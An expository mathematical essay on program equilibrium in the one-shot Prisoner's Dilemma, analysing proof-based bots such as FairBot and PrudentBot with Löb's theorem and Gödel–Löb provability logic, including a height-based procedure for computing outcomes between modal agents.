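DefectBot ignores its input, so PA proves "DefectBot(FairBot) = D" in a few lines. Let q be the opposite sentence, "DefectBot(FairBot) = C". FairBot cooperates if and only if PA proves q.

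| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | q → ⊥ | code of DefectBot |
| 2 | □q → □⊥ | line 1, facts 1 and 2 |
| 3 | □⊥ → □q | a contradiction implies everything |
| 4 | FairBot(DefectBot) = C ↔ □q | code of FairBot |
| 5 | FairBot(DefectBot) = C ↔ □⊥ | lines 2, 3 and 4 |

FairBot cooperates with DefectBot if and only if PA is inconsistent, so "FairBot defects against DefectBot" is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove that statement if it is consistent. PA+1 proves it immediately, because PA+1 adds ¬□⊥ as an axiom.

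If PA is sound, it doesn't prove that FairBot cooperates either, so it can't settle FairBot's move. Adding the false axiom □⊥ to PA gives a consistent theory that proves FairBot cooperates with DefectBot, even though FairBot actually defects.

Barasz and colleagues note that the same holds for any opponent X of DefectBot: PA cannot prove that "DefectBot(X) = C" has no proof, while PA+1 can. They call this distinction essential. (If FairBot has a budget, PA can settle the matter by checking every text up to that length, though such a proof is very long.)

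### Giving FairBot a stronger theory

Letting FairBot search for its proofs in PA+1 does not close the gap, even though PA+1 proves that PA is consistent. Let FairBot[m] be the FairBot that searches in PA+m, so FairBot[0] is the original. FairBot[m] cooperates with DefectBot if and only if PA+m proves q. PA+m refutes q, so it can prove q only if it is inconsistent.

| Bot | Cooperates with DefectBot if and only if | First level that proves it defects |
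|---|---|---|
| FairBot[0] | □⊥ | PA+1 |
| FairBot[1] | □□⊥ | PA+2 |
| FairBot[2] | □□□⊥ | PA+3 |

In general, "FairBot[m] defects against DefectBot" is equivalent to the consistency of PA+m. PA+m cannot prove its own consistency, but PA+(m+1) has it as an axiom. Searching for proofs in a stronger theory therefore lets a FairBot prove that weaker FairBots defect against DefectBot, but proving its own defection still requires the next theory up.

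This also affects the bot's opponents. In the 2026 interview with Oesterheld, Filan points out that programs have to coordinate on their proof systems, because a program that uses too strong a system is hard for others to prove things about. The two-sided FairBot avoids the problem here by acting on the first proof of either move. Its defection against DefectBot therefore stays provable at a low level, no matter how high its search can go.

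### FairBot is unexploitable, but PA cannot prove it

If PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. To see how much of this PA can prove, take a single opponent Y and let q now be "Y(FairBot) = C". FairBot is safe against Y if

FairBot(Y) = C → Y(FairBot) = C

By FairBot's code, this is equivalent to □q → q. By Löb's theorem, PA proves □q → q only if it proves q. So PA can prove FairBot safe against an opponent exactly when FairBot cooperates with that opponent. For DefectBot, q is refutable, so □q → q is again equivalent to ¬□⊥.

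PA+1 proves that FairBot is safe against DefectBot but is too weak to prove this for some other opponents. One example is a bot Y that cooperates if and only if PA is inconsistent. PA+1 proves that Y defects, so to prove FairBot safe it would have to prove that FairBot defects against Y. FairBot cooperates with Y if and only if PA proves □⊥, a condition written □□⊥. PA+1 would therefore have to prove ¬□□⊥, its own consistency, which it cannot do if it is consistent.

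The same construction works for every theory PA+n, using an opponent that cooperates if and only if ⊥ with n boxes in front of it is true. So none of these theories proves that FairBot is safe against all opponents.

The argument from outside works because it assumes that PA is sound, which is a stronger assumption than consistency and covers all opponents at once. Duclaux and colleagues likewise assume a sound proof system when they show that FairBot with a limited search is unexploitable. FairBot itself doesn't need the assumption, since its rule depends only on whether a certain proof exists, but a programmer needs it to know whether the bot is safe to submit.

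### PrudentBot

Against CooperateBot, FairBot cooperates and gets 3. Defecting would have earned it 5, because CooperateBot always cooperates. Barasz and colleagues wanted a bot that takes the larger payoff but still cooperates with FairBot and with itself. Patrick LaVictoire recalls in the online post announcing their paper that they found one only after two co-authors wrote a program to compute the outcomes of such games.

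```
PrudentBot(opponent):
    if PA proves "opponent(PrudentBot) = C"
       and PA+1 proves "opponent(DefectBot) = D":
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

The condition about PrudentBot, which we can call the *cooperation test*, is the same as FairBot's. The condition about DefectBot, the *DefectBot test*, filters out opponents that cooperate no matter what they face. A proof in PA+1 is a proof in PA from the assumption ¬□⊥, so the whole rule is

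PrudentBot(Y) = C ↔ □(Y(PrudentBot) = C) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → Y(DefectBot) = D)

If PA is sound, the cooperation test makes PrudentBot unexploitable, just as it does FairBot.

CooperateBot passes the cooperation test. To pass the DefectBot test, PA+1 would have to prove that CooperateBot defects against DefectBot. But PA+1 proves that CooperateBot cooperates with everyone, so it could prove the opposite only if it were inconsistent. This gives

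PrudentBot(CooperateBot) = C ↔ □□⊥

PA+1 is consistent, so PrudentBot defects and the outcome is (D, C). PA+2 is the first level that proves it.

PrudentBot defects against DefectBot because DefectBot fails the cooperation test unless PA is inconsistent. As with FairBot, PA+1 proves this defection, so PrudentBot can pass its own DefectBot test.

For the game with FairBot, let A be "PrudentBot(FairBot) = C" and B be "FairBot(PrudentBot) = C".

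| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ¬□⊥ → FairBot(DefectBot) = D | FairBot(DefectBot) = C ↔ □⊥ |
| 2 | □(¬□⊥ → FairBot(DefectBot) = D) | line 1, fact 1 |
| 3 | □B → A | code of PrudentBot, line 2 |
| 4 | □A → B | code of FairBot |
| 5 | A ∧ B | lines 3 and 4, Löb cycle |

Line 2 lets PrudentBot get around Gödel's theorem. PA cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, but it can prove that PA+1 proves this, because that only requires checking a specific proof. Once PA has verified that FairBot passes the DefectBot test, PrudentBot's rule reduces to FairBot's, and the two cooperate as two FairBots would.

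Two PrudentBots cooperate for the same reason. PA+1 proves that each defects against DefectBot, and PA can verify both proofs, so only the two implications of a Löb cycle remain.

| PrudentBot's opponent | Outcome | First level that proves PrudentBot's move |
|---|---|---|
| FairBot | (C, C) | PA |
| PrudentBot | (C, C) | PA |
| DefectBot | (D, D) | PA+1 |
| CooperateBot | (D, C) | PA+2 |

### What happens if both tests use PA

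It would be simpler to run both tests in PA. Call the resulting program WeakPrudentBot:

WeakPrudentBot(Y) = C ↔ □(Y(WeakPrudentBot) = C) ∧ □(Y(DefectBot) = D)

When Y is FairBot, the DefectBot test requires PA to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, which amounts to PA proving its own consistency. PA cannot do this, so FairBot fails the test and WeakPrudentBot defects. FairBot then finds no proof that WeakPrudentBot cooperates, so it defects too.

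WeakPrudentBot also defects against itself. Like FairBot, it cooperates with DefectBot if and only if PA is inconsistent, so PA cannot prove that it defects against DefectBot. LaVictoire and colleagues give this loss of self-cooperation as the reason the DefectBot test needs the stronger theory.

The problem is much wider. Barasz and colleagues call a bot a *modal agent* if its rule is a formula about the moves its opponent makes against it or against simpler modal agents, and every mention of a move in the formula is inside a □. FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents, while CliqueBot, which compares texts, is not. A commenter on the announcement by Barasz and colleagues observed that if PA proves that a modal agent cooperates with one opponent, PA cannot prove that the agent defects against another.

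If PA is inconsistent, it proves everything, so every □ statement in the agent's rule is true and the agent makes the same move against every opponent. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves that □⊥ implies that move. If PA also proved that the agent makes the other move against some opponent, it would prove ¬□⊥, which states PA's own consistency.

WeakPrudentBot cooperates only if PA proves both that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against DefectBot. PA cannot prove both about any modal agent, so WeakPrudentBot defects against all of them. A program that reads its opponent's source code could still meet both conditions, for instance by cooperating with WeakPrudentBot's exact source code and defecting against everything else.

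The same fact limits what any modal agent can achieve. Let UnfairBot cooperate if and only if PA proves that its opponent defects against it. For an agent to get both FairBot and UnfairBot to cooperate, PA would have to prove that it cooperates with FairBot and defects against UnfairBot, which is impossible for any modal agent. PrudentBot, for example, gets FairBot to cooperate but ends in mutual defection with UnfairBot.

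### What a level above PA+1 would gain

PA+1 is strong enough for PrudentBot's DefectBot test when the opponent is FairBot or another PrudentBot. It is too weak when the opponent is FairBot[1], so PrudentBot defects against FairBot[1]. If PrudentBot ran the test in PA+2, the two would cooperate.

Barasz and colleagues remark that a much higher level would let PrudentBot cooperate with more bots without making it less safe. Its safety comes from the cooperation test, which doesn't change. PrudentBot would still defect against CooperateBot, since no consistent theory on the ladder proves that CooperateBot defects.

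PrudentBot(m, n) is the version of PrudentBot that runs its cooperation test in PA+m and its DefectBot test in PA+n, so the original is PrudentBot(0, 1). By the same calculation as for FairBot[m], PrudentBot(m, n)'s defection against DefectBot is provable from PA+(m+1) but not from any lower PA+k. Therefore, PrudentBot(m, n) and PrudentBot(m′, n′) cooperate if and only if n is greater than m′ and n′ is greater than m.

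LaVictoire gave this condition in reply to Slepnev, who had asked whether PrudentBots of different strengths cooperate. PrudentBot(0, 1) and PrudentBot(1, 2), for example, defect against each other because PA+1 cannot prove that the stronger bot defects against DefectBot. LaVictoire advised keeping the cooperation test in PA and running the DefectBot test in PA+n for some large n. PrudentBot(0, 100) cooperates with both PrudentBot(0, 1) and PrudentBot(99, 1000).

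He saw no simple downside to this version. When someone suggested replacing PA+n with the far stronger axioms of set theory, he agreed that this would be even better in practice, though □ could no longer express the rule. One side effect is that an opponent needs a stronger theory than before to prove how PrudentBot treats CooperateBot. PrudentBot(0, n) cooperates with CooperateBot if and only if PA+n is inconsistent, so proving that it defects takes PA+(n+1).

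No choice of proof levels lets PrudentBot cooperate with every conditional cooperator. Barasz and colleagues define WaitFairBot_K, which cooperates if and only if PA+K is consistent and proves that the opponent cooperates. No level below PA+(K+1) can prove that WaitFairBot_K cooperates, so PrudentBot's cooperation test fails however strong its DefectBot test is. The paper states that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to cooperate with WaitFairBot_K when K is large enough.

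### Why PrudentBot asks about a third party

PrudentBot's payoff depends on how its opponent treats PrudentBot, yet it checks how the opponent treats DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues admit that referring to other bots feels a bit clunky, and Oesterheld calls the test hacky in his conversation with Filan. He thinks it is more natural to ask whether the opponent would still cooperate if PrudentBot defected, and cooperation with DefectBot is only a rough substitute for that.

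The third party turns out to be necessary. Let X be a modal agent whose rule mentions only how its opponent plays against X. (The rule may also mention X's own move, but Barasz and colleagues show that this makes no difference.)

**Theorem.** If PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, then PA proves that X cooperates with CooperateBot.

For the proof, write X's rule as φ(p), where p stands for "my opponent cooperates with me". CooperateBot always cooperates, so against it p can be replaced by a provable sentence such as 0 = 0:

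X(CooperateBot) = C ↔ φ(0 = 0)

FairBot cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. Writing A for "X(FairBot) = C", this gives

A ↔ φ(□A)

Now suppose PA proves A. By fact 1 it also proves □A, so □A and 0 = 0 are provably equivalent. Replacing one with the other inside φ does not change what PA can prove, so PA proves φ(0 = 0), and X cooperates with CooperateBot.

If PA can prove that X cooperates with FairBot, it can also prove that FairBot cooperates with X. A bot that looks only at its own game then cannot tell FairBot from CooperateBot. Since FairBot cooperates only with opponents whose cooperation PA can prove, every such bot must give up either FairBot's cooperation or the chance to exploit CooperateBot.

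Filan and Oesterheld consider a simpler replacement for PrudentBot. This bot first searches for a proof of "if I defect, my opponent cooperates" and defects if it finds one. Otherwise, it plays like FairBot. It exploits CooperateBot, but PA cannot prove that it cooperates with anyone, because that would require proving that the first search fails, and PA cannot prove that any search fails. FairBot therefore defects against it. In the interview, Oesterheld suspects an obstacle of this kind and says that PrudentBot faces it too. To cooperate with FairBot, PrudentBot needs a proof that FairBot finds no proof of DefectBot's cooperation. PA cannot prove this, so PrudentBot runs that test in PA+1.

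One commenter on the announcement by Barasz and colleagues proposed a bot that defects if PA proves a contradiction and otherwise cooperates if PA proves that both players make the same move. It cooperates with an exact copy of itself and exploits CooperateBot, but by the theorem it cannot get FairBot's cooperation. Its inventor suggested that FairBot might be at fault. If PA were inconsistent, FairBot would find a proof of anything and cooperate with everyone, so the best reply would be to defect. The proposed bot would do so, and because FairBot cannot rule out the inconsistency, it does not cooperate with the proposed bot even though PA is in fact consistent. LaVictoire found this interesting but kept his intuition that a good decision theory should reach cooperation with FairBot.

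### Is it right to exploit CooperateBot?

All this work assumes that cooperating with CooperateBot is a mistake. One could equally see it as a virtue that FairBot returns the cooperation of a bot that always cooperates. LaVictoire and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that someone might see little wrong with this, and they respond with an example.

You have a cold and are deciding whether to go out. Left to yourself, you would stay at home and infect nobody. But the virus has a "choice" too, since it could mutate, put you in hospital and have a small chance of causing a full outbreak there. You know that it almost certainly won't. On paper this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot, so returning the favour would mean going out to infect your friends. Nobody thinks that you should. (A virus that makes its host sicker usually spreads less, as Barasz and colleagues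 concede, so even the virus's temptation to defect is part of the fiction.)

Things in nature don't come labeled as agents, and almost anything that doesn't harm us could count as a CooperateBot in a suitably constructed game. LaVictoire writes that an agent should not make concessions to rocks that happened not to fall on it.

The argument works only if the payoffs already include everything the player cares about. LaVictoire and colleagues note that someone who values the virus's welfare as much as that of healthy friends is not in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The online essay *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* makes the same point about people with an impulse toward altruism, honour or fairness, who prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting the other player, whatever the sums of money involved. Much of the discomfort about exploiting CooperateBot may come from picturing it as a trusting person.

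Defecting against CooperateBot may also be a mistake for a completely selfish player, because others may be watching. A commenter on the announcement by Barasz and colleagues described a family of bots as an example. PsTitTatBot[0] is CooperateBot. Each later PsTitTatBot[N] works out what its opponent would do against PsTitTatBot[N−1] and does the same. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, so PsTitTatBot[1] defects against PrudentBot, and PrudentBot and PsTitTatBot[N] defect against each other at every level from 1 up. FairBot cooperates with the whole family.

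With the payoffs used here, PrudentBot gets 5 against CooperateBot and 1 against each higher member of the family, while FairBot gets 3 against all of them. If the two bots' results differ only against these opponents, PrudentBot scores higher overall when CooperateBots outnumber the rest of the family. LaVictoire accepted that the question depends on these frequencies, and was content to defect because he regards CooperateBots as naturally occurring and the others as contrived.

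Oesterheld is less sure. He tells Filan that a programmer who knows the theory might randomise between submitting CooperateBot and submitting bots that check how the opponent treats CooperateBot. Anyone who meets a CooperateBot from such a programmer should suspect that one of the other bots is also simulating their move. He adds that tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move in a repeated game, also cooperates with unconditional cooperators, and people still consider it reasonable. Filan objects that most things in the world, such as a water bottle, are not agents, and he worries about a program that has to consider what else the bottle might have done if physics were different. He also points out that people submit badly designed programs to real tournaments, and that one would like to exploit those programs.

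The two mostly agree about tournaments. Oesterheld guesses that perhaps 30% of entries do nothing useful, while very few test how others treat CooperateBot, so exploiting CooperateBots should be a good strategy. He imagines a tournament in which programs learn who wrote their opponent. Programs should then be cautious about exploiting a CooperateBot from someone who has published on program equilibrium, but a newcomer's CooperateBot would probably be a mistake they could exploit.

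Evolution gives a reason to exploit CooperateBot besides the extra payoff. Suppose programs reproduce in proportion to their scores. In a population of FairBots, a CooperateBot scores as well as everyone else, so CooperateBots can become common by chance, and DefectBots can then spread by exploiting them. Another commenter on the announcement used this to argue that cooperation among FairBots is unstable. PrudentBots would keep CooperateBots rare, but the commenter doubted that this solves the problem. FairBots score as well among PrudentBots as PrudentBots do, so the population can drift back to FairBots and then to CooperateBots.

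## How to compute the outcome of any pairing

The proofs about FairBot and PrudentBot each relied on some feature of the pair, such as a Löb cycle. For a new pair, it can be hard to guess which proof to look for. But if both bots' rules mention only what is provable, a short mechanical calculation gives both moves, along with the weakest theory among PA, PA+1, PA+2 and so on that can prove each move.

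### Writing a bot as a formula

The calculation uses *Gödel–Löb provability logic*, or GL, which is ordinary propositional logic with the symbol □ added. Its formulas are built from ⊥ and letters such as p and q, which stand for arbitrary sentences, using "and", "or", "not", "implies" and □. GL has no numbers or quantifiers ("for every", "there is"). Its axioms for □ are fact 2 about provability and a formula version of Löb's theorem, □(□φ → φ) → □φ. It also has a rule that lets us conclude □φ once we have proved φ.

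We translate a GL formula into arithmetic by replacing each letter with a sentence of PA and reading □ as "PA proves". *A primer on provability logic* explains that GL proves a formula if and only if PA proves all its translations. Robert Solovay proved the harder half of this. Arbital's *Provability logic* points out that GL, unlike PA, is decidable, which means a mechanical test can determine whether GL proves a given formula.

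A bot fits into GL if it is a modal agent. Barasz and colleagues define these agents in stages. X is a modal agent of *rank* k if there are modal agents Y₁, …, Yₙ, all of rank below k, and a GL formula φ with every letter inside a □, such that for every opponent Z, PA proves

X(Z) = C ↔ φ(Z(X) = C, Z(Y₁) = C, …, Z(Yₙ) = C)

An agent of rank 0 has no Y's, so its rule mentions only how the opponent plays against the agent itself. In the table below, p means "my opponent cooperates with me" and q means "my opponent cooperates with DefectBot".

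| Bot | Cooperates if and only if | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| DefectBot | ⊥ | 0 |
| CooperateBot | ¬⊥ | 0 |
| FairBot | □p | 0 |
| PrudentBot | □p ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬q) | 1 |

The online introduction *Modal combat* explains that ranks prevent circular definitions. To find out how PrudentBot plays against itself, we need to know how it plays against DefectBot, which in turn depends on how DefectBot plays against itself. Each step replaces a player with one of lower rank, so the process ends.

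### Why there is exactly one outcome

Suppose two agents of rank 0 play each other, and let A and B be the sentences that they cooperate. Their rules give A ↔ φ(B) and B ↔ χ(A), where φ and χ are the two agents' formulas. Substituting the second into the first gives A ↔ φ(χ(A)), an equation with A on both sides. Two theorems guarantee that this equation has a solution and that the solution is unique.

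**Fixed-point theorem.** Let φ(p) be a GL formula in which every occurrence of p is inside a □. Then there is a formula ψ that does not contain p such that GL proves ψ ↔ φ(ψ).

**Uniqueness theorem.** Let φ(p) be such a formula, with no letters other than p. If PA proves A ↔ φ(A) and A′ ↔ φ(A′), then PA proves A ↔ A′.

Both theorems extend to formulas with further letters, and to several equations at once. The condition on p is essential, as a few small equations show:

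| Equation | Solutions |
|---|---|
| p ↔ p | every sentence |
| p ↔ ¬p | none |
| p ↔ □p | ¬⊥ |
| p ↔ □¬p | □⊥ |
| p ↔ ¬□p | ¬□⊥ |

The first two equations come from bots that respond to each other's actual moves. When p is inside a □, the equation has exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence. FairBot against an exact copy of itself gives p ↔ □p. UnfairBot, which cooperates with provable defectors, gives p ↔ □¬p against its own copy. The solution to the UnfairBot equation is □⊥, which is false, so the two UnfairBots defect. The last equation defines Gödel's sentence G.

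For agents of higher rank, Barasz and colleagues first solve the games against simpler agents and then substitute the results. They prove that for any two modal agents X and Y, there is a formula ψ without propositional variables such that PA proves X(Y) = C ↔ ψ. The formula depends only on the two agents' rules, not on the code that implements them.

A formula without letters translates into one sentence of arithmetic, which is either true or false, so two modal agents always have exactly one outcome. PA proves the equivalence with ψ but may be unable to prove or refute ψ, as when FairBot plays DefectBot and ψ is □⊥.

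The normal form theorem, one of the oldest results of provability logic according to *On GL* (Boolos, 2010), limits the possible solutions. By this theorem, every formula without letters is equivalent to a combination of ⊥, □⊥, □□⊥ and so on, using only "and", "or" and "not". Each sentence in this list except ⊥ means that some level of the ladder is inconsistent. The outcome of a game between modal agents therefore depends only on which levels are consistent, and all levels are consistent if PA is sound.

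### Truth at each height

There is a way to find the solution without any algebra, which Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* describes in terms of possible worlds. Imagine a chain of worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. The number of a world is its *height*. At each height, ⊥ is false, and "and", "or", "not" and "implies" work as usual. The rule for □ is:

□φ is true at height w if and only if φ is true at every height below w.

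There are no heights below 0, so every sentence of the form □φ is true there, including □⊥. At height 1, □⊥ is false, because ⊥ is false at height 0. Each extra box delays the change by one height:

| Sentence | Height 0 | Height 1 | Height 2 | Height 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| □⊥ | true | false | false | false |
| □□⊥ | true | true | false | false |
| □□□⊥ | true | true | true | false |

At height 0, PA is inconsistent. At height 1, PA is consistent but PA+1 is not. In general, the lowest inconsistent level at height w is PA+w, so each step up makes one more level consistent. If PA is sound, every level is consistent in reality, so none of these worlds matches it.

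The heights also show why p has to be inside a □. In p ↔ ¬□p, the value of p at each height depends only on its values at lower heights, so exactly one value is possible. At height 0, □p is true, so p is false. At height 1, □p is false because p was false at height 0, so p is true, and it stays true from then on. In p ↔ p and p ↔ ¬p, the value at a height depends on itself, so either value works in the first and no value works in the second.

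Logicians also use diagrams in which chains of worlds branch. A single chain is enough for formulas without letters, because their truth at a world depends only on the length of the longest chain below that world.

### The procedure

To find the outcome of a game between two modal agents:

1. Write down both agents' rules, along with the rules for any games against simpler agents that they mention.
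2. At height 0, count every □ as true, and work out the moves.
3. At each further height, count □φ as true if both □φ and φ were true at the height before.
4. Stop when every □ has the same value at two successive heights.

The final moves are the ones the players actually make. If a player's final move holds from height n up, but not at height n−1, then PA+n is the lowest level that proves it. If the move is the same at every height, PA proves it.

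PrudentBot against CooperateBot is a good example because PrudentBot's move changes late. Let p be "CooperateBot cooperates with PrudentBot" and q be "CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot". Both are true at every height because CooperateBot cooperates with everyone. PrudentBot cooperates if and only if □p and □(¬□⊥ → ¬q) are both true.

| Height | □⊥ | ¬□⊥ → ¬q | □(¬□⊥ → ¬q) | □p | PrudentBot's move |
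|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true | true | C |
| 1 | false | false | true | true | C |
| 2 | false | false | false | true | D |
| 3 | false | false | false | true | D |

At height 0, □⊥ is true, so the implication ¬□⊥ → ¬q is true because its "if" part is false. At height 1, PA is consistent and CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so the implication is false. The box in front of the implication is still true at height 1 because it depends only on height 0. At height 2, the box also depends on height 1, so it becomes false and PrudentBot defects.

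Every box has the same value at heights 2 and 3, so the calculation is finished. PrudentBot cooperates at heights 0 and 1 and defects from height 2 up, so its actual move is to defect. PA+2 is the lowest level that proves that it defects.

The computation can stop once every □ keeps its value from one height to the next, because step 3 then has the same inputs and must keep giving the same results. An unchanged move is not enough to justify stopping, since PrudentBot's move was the same at heights 0 and 1, but □⊥ had changed, and that changed the move at height 2.

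The calculation always ends. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma*, an online post, proves that each □φ changes its value at most once, because if φ is false at some height, □φ is false at every height above it. So if N different boxed sentences appear in the calculation, their values change at most N times in total, and every value is final by height N. Arbital gives a similar bound based on the number of boxes. PA+N therefore always settles both moves, although a much lower level is often enough.

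### Why heights correspond to levels of the ladder

The procedure depends on the following fact, for any sentence ψ that says how one modal agent plays against another:

PA+n proves ψ if and only if ψ is true at every height from n up.

We can reduce this to the case of PA itself. We write □ⁿ⊥ for ⊥ with n boxes in front. PA+n is PA with the assumption ¬□ⁿ⊥, so it proves ψ exactly when PA proves ¬□ⁿ⊥ → ψ. Since □ⁿ⊥ is true exactly at heights below n, the implication is true at all those heights. At height n and above, it is true exactly when ψ is. We therefore only need to show that PA proves a sentence of this kind if and only if the sentence is true at every height.

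If it is true at every height, then GL proves it, by a standard completeness theorem for diagrams of worlds, and so does PA.

For the other direction, suppose that ψ is false at some height k, and consider the sentence

□ᵏ⁺¹⊥ → □ᵏ⊥

The sentence □ᵏ⁺¹⊥ → □ᵏ⊥ is false only at height k, where ψ is false too. So ψ implies it at every height, and PA proves that implication. If PA also proved ψ, it would prove this sentence, which has the form □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, PA would then prove □ᵏ⊥, which is false. So if PA is sound, it does not prove ψ.

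Soundness also explains why a player's final move is the one it actually makes. If a player defects at every height from n up, PA+n proves that it defects, and a sound theory proves only true sentences.

### The ten pairings of four bots

Here are the results for DefectBot, CooperateBot, FairBot and PrudentBot.

| First player | Second player | Outcome | Lowest level that proves the first player's move | Lowest level that proves the second player's move |
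|---|---|---|---|---|
| DefectBot | DefectBot | (D, D) | PA | PA |
| DefectBot | CooperateBot | (D, C) | PA | PA |
| DefectBot | FairBot | (D, D) | PA | PA+1 |
| DefectBot | PrudentBot | (D, D) | PA | PA+1 |
| CooperateBot | CooperateBot | (C, C) | PA | PA |
| CooperateBot | FairBot | (C, C) | PA | PA |
| CooperateBot | PrudentBot | (C, D) | PA | PA+2 |
| FairBot | FairBot | (C, C) | PA | PA |
| FairBot | PrudentBot | (C, C) | PA | PA |
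| PrudentBot | PrudentBot | (C, C) | PA | PA |

Only three moves require more than PA to prove. Against DefectBot, both FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate at height 0, where every statement of the form □φ is true, and defect from height 1 up. Against CooperateBot, PrudentBot cooperates at heights 0 and 1 and defects from height 2 up.

Two FairBots cooperate at height 0. At height 1, □p is true for each because the other cooperated at height 0, so they cooperate again, and the same happens at every greater height. The rule for □ has Löb's theorem built in, so the calculation doesn't use the theorem explicitly. If a sentence is true at a height whenever it is true at all lower heights, then by induction it is true at every height.

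Against PrudentBot, FairBot must also pass the test □(¬□⊥ → ¬q), where q means that FairBot cooperates with DefectBot. At height 0, FairBot does cooperate with DefectBot, but the implication still holds because ¬□⊥ is false there. From height 1 up, FairBot defects against DefectBot, so the implication holds there too. The test is therefore passed at every height, so FairBot and PrudentBot play like two FairBots.

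WeakPrudentBot runs both tests in PA, so it has □¬q instead. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at height 0, which makes □¬q false from height 1 up, so cooperation fails. Running a test in PA+n amounts to ignoring what happens below height n.

### Why no one waits long enough for WaitFairBot

Heights can also be used to prove results about all modal agents at once. For example, Barasz and colleagues claim that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot will fail to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot_K when K is large enough. WaitFairBot_K cooperates only if PA+K is consistent and proves that its opponent cooperates. They left out the proof because it was too long, but they suggest using heights in a footnote, and the part that rules out mutual cooperation is short.

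Let X be a modal agent that defects against DefectBot from height n up, and choose K to be at least n. PA+K is inconsistent at heights 0 to K, so WaitFairBot_K defects against everyone at those heights. X's move at each height depends only on its opponent's moves at lower heights. X therefore plays as it would against DefectBot up to height K+1, and since K is at least n, it defects at height K.

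WaitFairBot_K can first cooperate at height K+1, where PA+K is consistent, but only if X cooperates at every lower height from K up. The same condition applies at every greater height. Since X defects at height K, WaitFairBot_K defects against X at every height, and also in reality.

X needs evidence of cooperation before its cutoff at height n, but WaitFairBot_K provides none until later. Searching for proofs in a stronger theory raises X's cutoff, but there is always a WaitFairBot that waits longer.

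### Coordinating through unreal worlds

No real move happens at height 0, since PA is consistent, but a bot's play there can still affect real outcomes because other bots can base their moves on it. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* uses this for a variant of the game with a much larger reward for exploiting the other player. Each player gets 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, but a player who defects against a cooperator gets 10, while the cooperator gets 0.

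In this variant, two players would do better to take turns exploiting each other than to cooperate. In a single round they could toss a coin to decide who gets the 10, for an average of 5 each, but they have no shared coin. The post gives each player two modal agents and lets the player choose one at random:

| Player | Agent | Cooperates with Z if and only if |
|---|---|---|
| First | X₁ | □(¬□⊥ → Z(X₁) = D) |
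| First | X₂ | ¬□(¬□⊥ → Z(X₂) = C) |
| Second | Y₁ | □(□⊥ → Z(Y₁) = C) |
| Second | Y₂ | □(□⊥ → Z(Y₂) = D) |

At height 0, X₁ signals by cooperating and X₂ by defecting, whatever the opponent does. The rules for Y₁ and Y₂ depend only on this signal, because they contain the condition □⊥, which is true only at height 0. From height 1 up, Y₁ cooperates if the signal was C, and Y₂ cooperates if it was D. X₁ and X₂ ignore height 0 and end up doing the opposite of what their opponent does from height 1 up.

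As a result, X₁ exploits Y₁, Y₁ exploits X₂, X₂ exploits Y₂, and Y₂ exploits X₁. If both players choose with equal probability, each has an even chance of getting the payoff of 10.

This arrangement is unstable because the second player could submit DefectBot, which exploits both X₁ and X₂, and get 10 every time. The post fixes this with two infinite families of agents, and proves that neither player can then average more than 5 by switching.

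### The program that checked the results

Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff wrote a program that works out how two modal agents play against each other, and published it in a repository called *provability*. They and their co-authors report using it to check the paper's results.

Testing whether GL proves a formula can take a long time in general. The problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. But according to *A primer on provability logic*, the program was fast enough for the examples in the paper. Games between modal agents are easier than the general problem because their solutions contain no letters. With N boxed sentences, a table of heights needs at most N+2 rows.

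Such a program can catch mistakes in handwritten proofs. When researchers later extended it to a different kind of decision procedure, its output contradicted a result they thought they had proved on a whiteboard, and the error was in their proof. However, the program could also have bugs. Formal verification, in which a proof assistant checks every step of a proof, came later, and Levine mentions a 2026 example in Lean 4.

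### Bots that the method does not cover

Barasz and colleagues prove that CliqueBot is not a modal agent. They call two bots *behaviorally equivalent* if, for every opponent, PA proves that both make the same move. They show that a modal agent always treats equivalent bots alike. CliqueBot doesn't, because it defects against programs that are equivalent to it but have different text.

The calculation still works when a modal agent plays CliqueBot. PA can compare two specific texts, so it proves that CliqueBot defects against any program with a different text. FairBot and PrudentBot therefore defect against CliqueBot, as they do against DefectBot.

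Programs that read their opponent's text can exploit bots that are safe against every modal agent. Barasz and colleagues give the example of JustBot, which cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with *FairBot*. FairBot's rule has the same condition, so the two bots are equivalent and no modal agent can exploit JustBot. But a program that cooperates with FairBot's exact text and defects against everything else does exploit it. JustBot cooperates because it finds a proof that this program cooperates with FairBot, and the program defects because JustBot's text differs from FairBot's.

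The method also doesn't cover bots whose rules contain quantifiers. An example is a bot that cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent is unexploitable. "Unexploitable" is a claim about every possible program, which GL cannot express. Adding quantifiers to provability logic makes it undecidable, as Arbital notes, so no algorithm could decide every formula of the larger logic. Barasz and colleagues list finding a practical way to study such bots as an open problem.

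Finally, the method does not cover a player we can call OmegaBot, which cooperates if and only if PA+ω is consistent. If PA is sound, OmegaBot cooperates with everyone, but no level of the ladder can prove this, because even PA+ω cannot prove its own consistency. For any two modal agents, some finite level proves the outcome of their game, so OmegaBot is not a modal agent.

FairBot's move against OmegaBot is easier to settle. PA can prove that if PA+ω is consistent, then so is PA. A PA proof that OmegaBot cooperates would therefore give a PA proof of PA's consistency, which is impossible unless PA is inconsistent. PA can carry out this argument, so PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against OmegaBot, even though no level can prove that OmegaBot cooperates.

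## FairBot against AntiFairBot: an outcome neither player can prove

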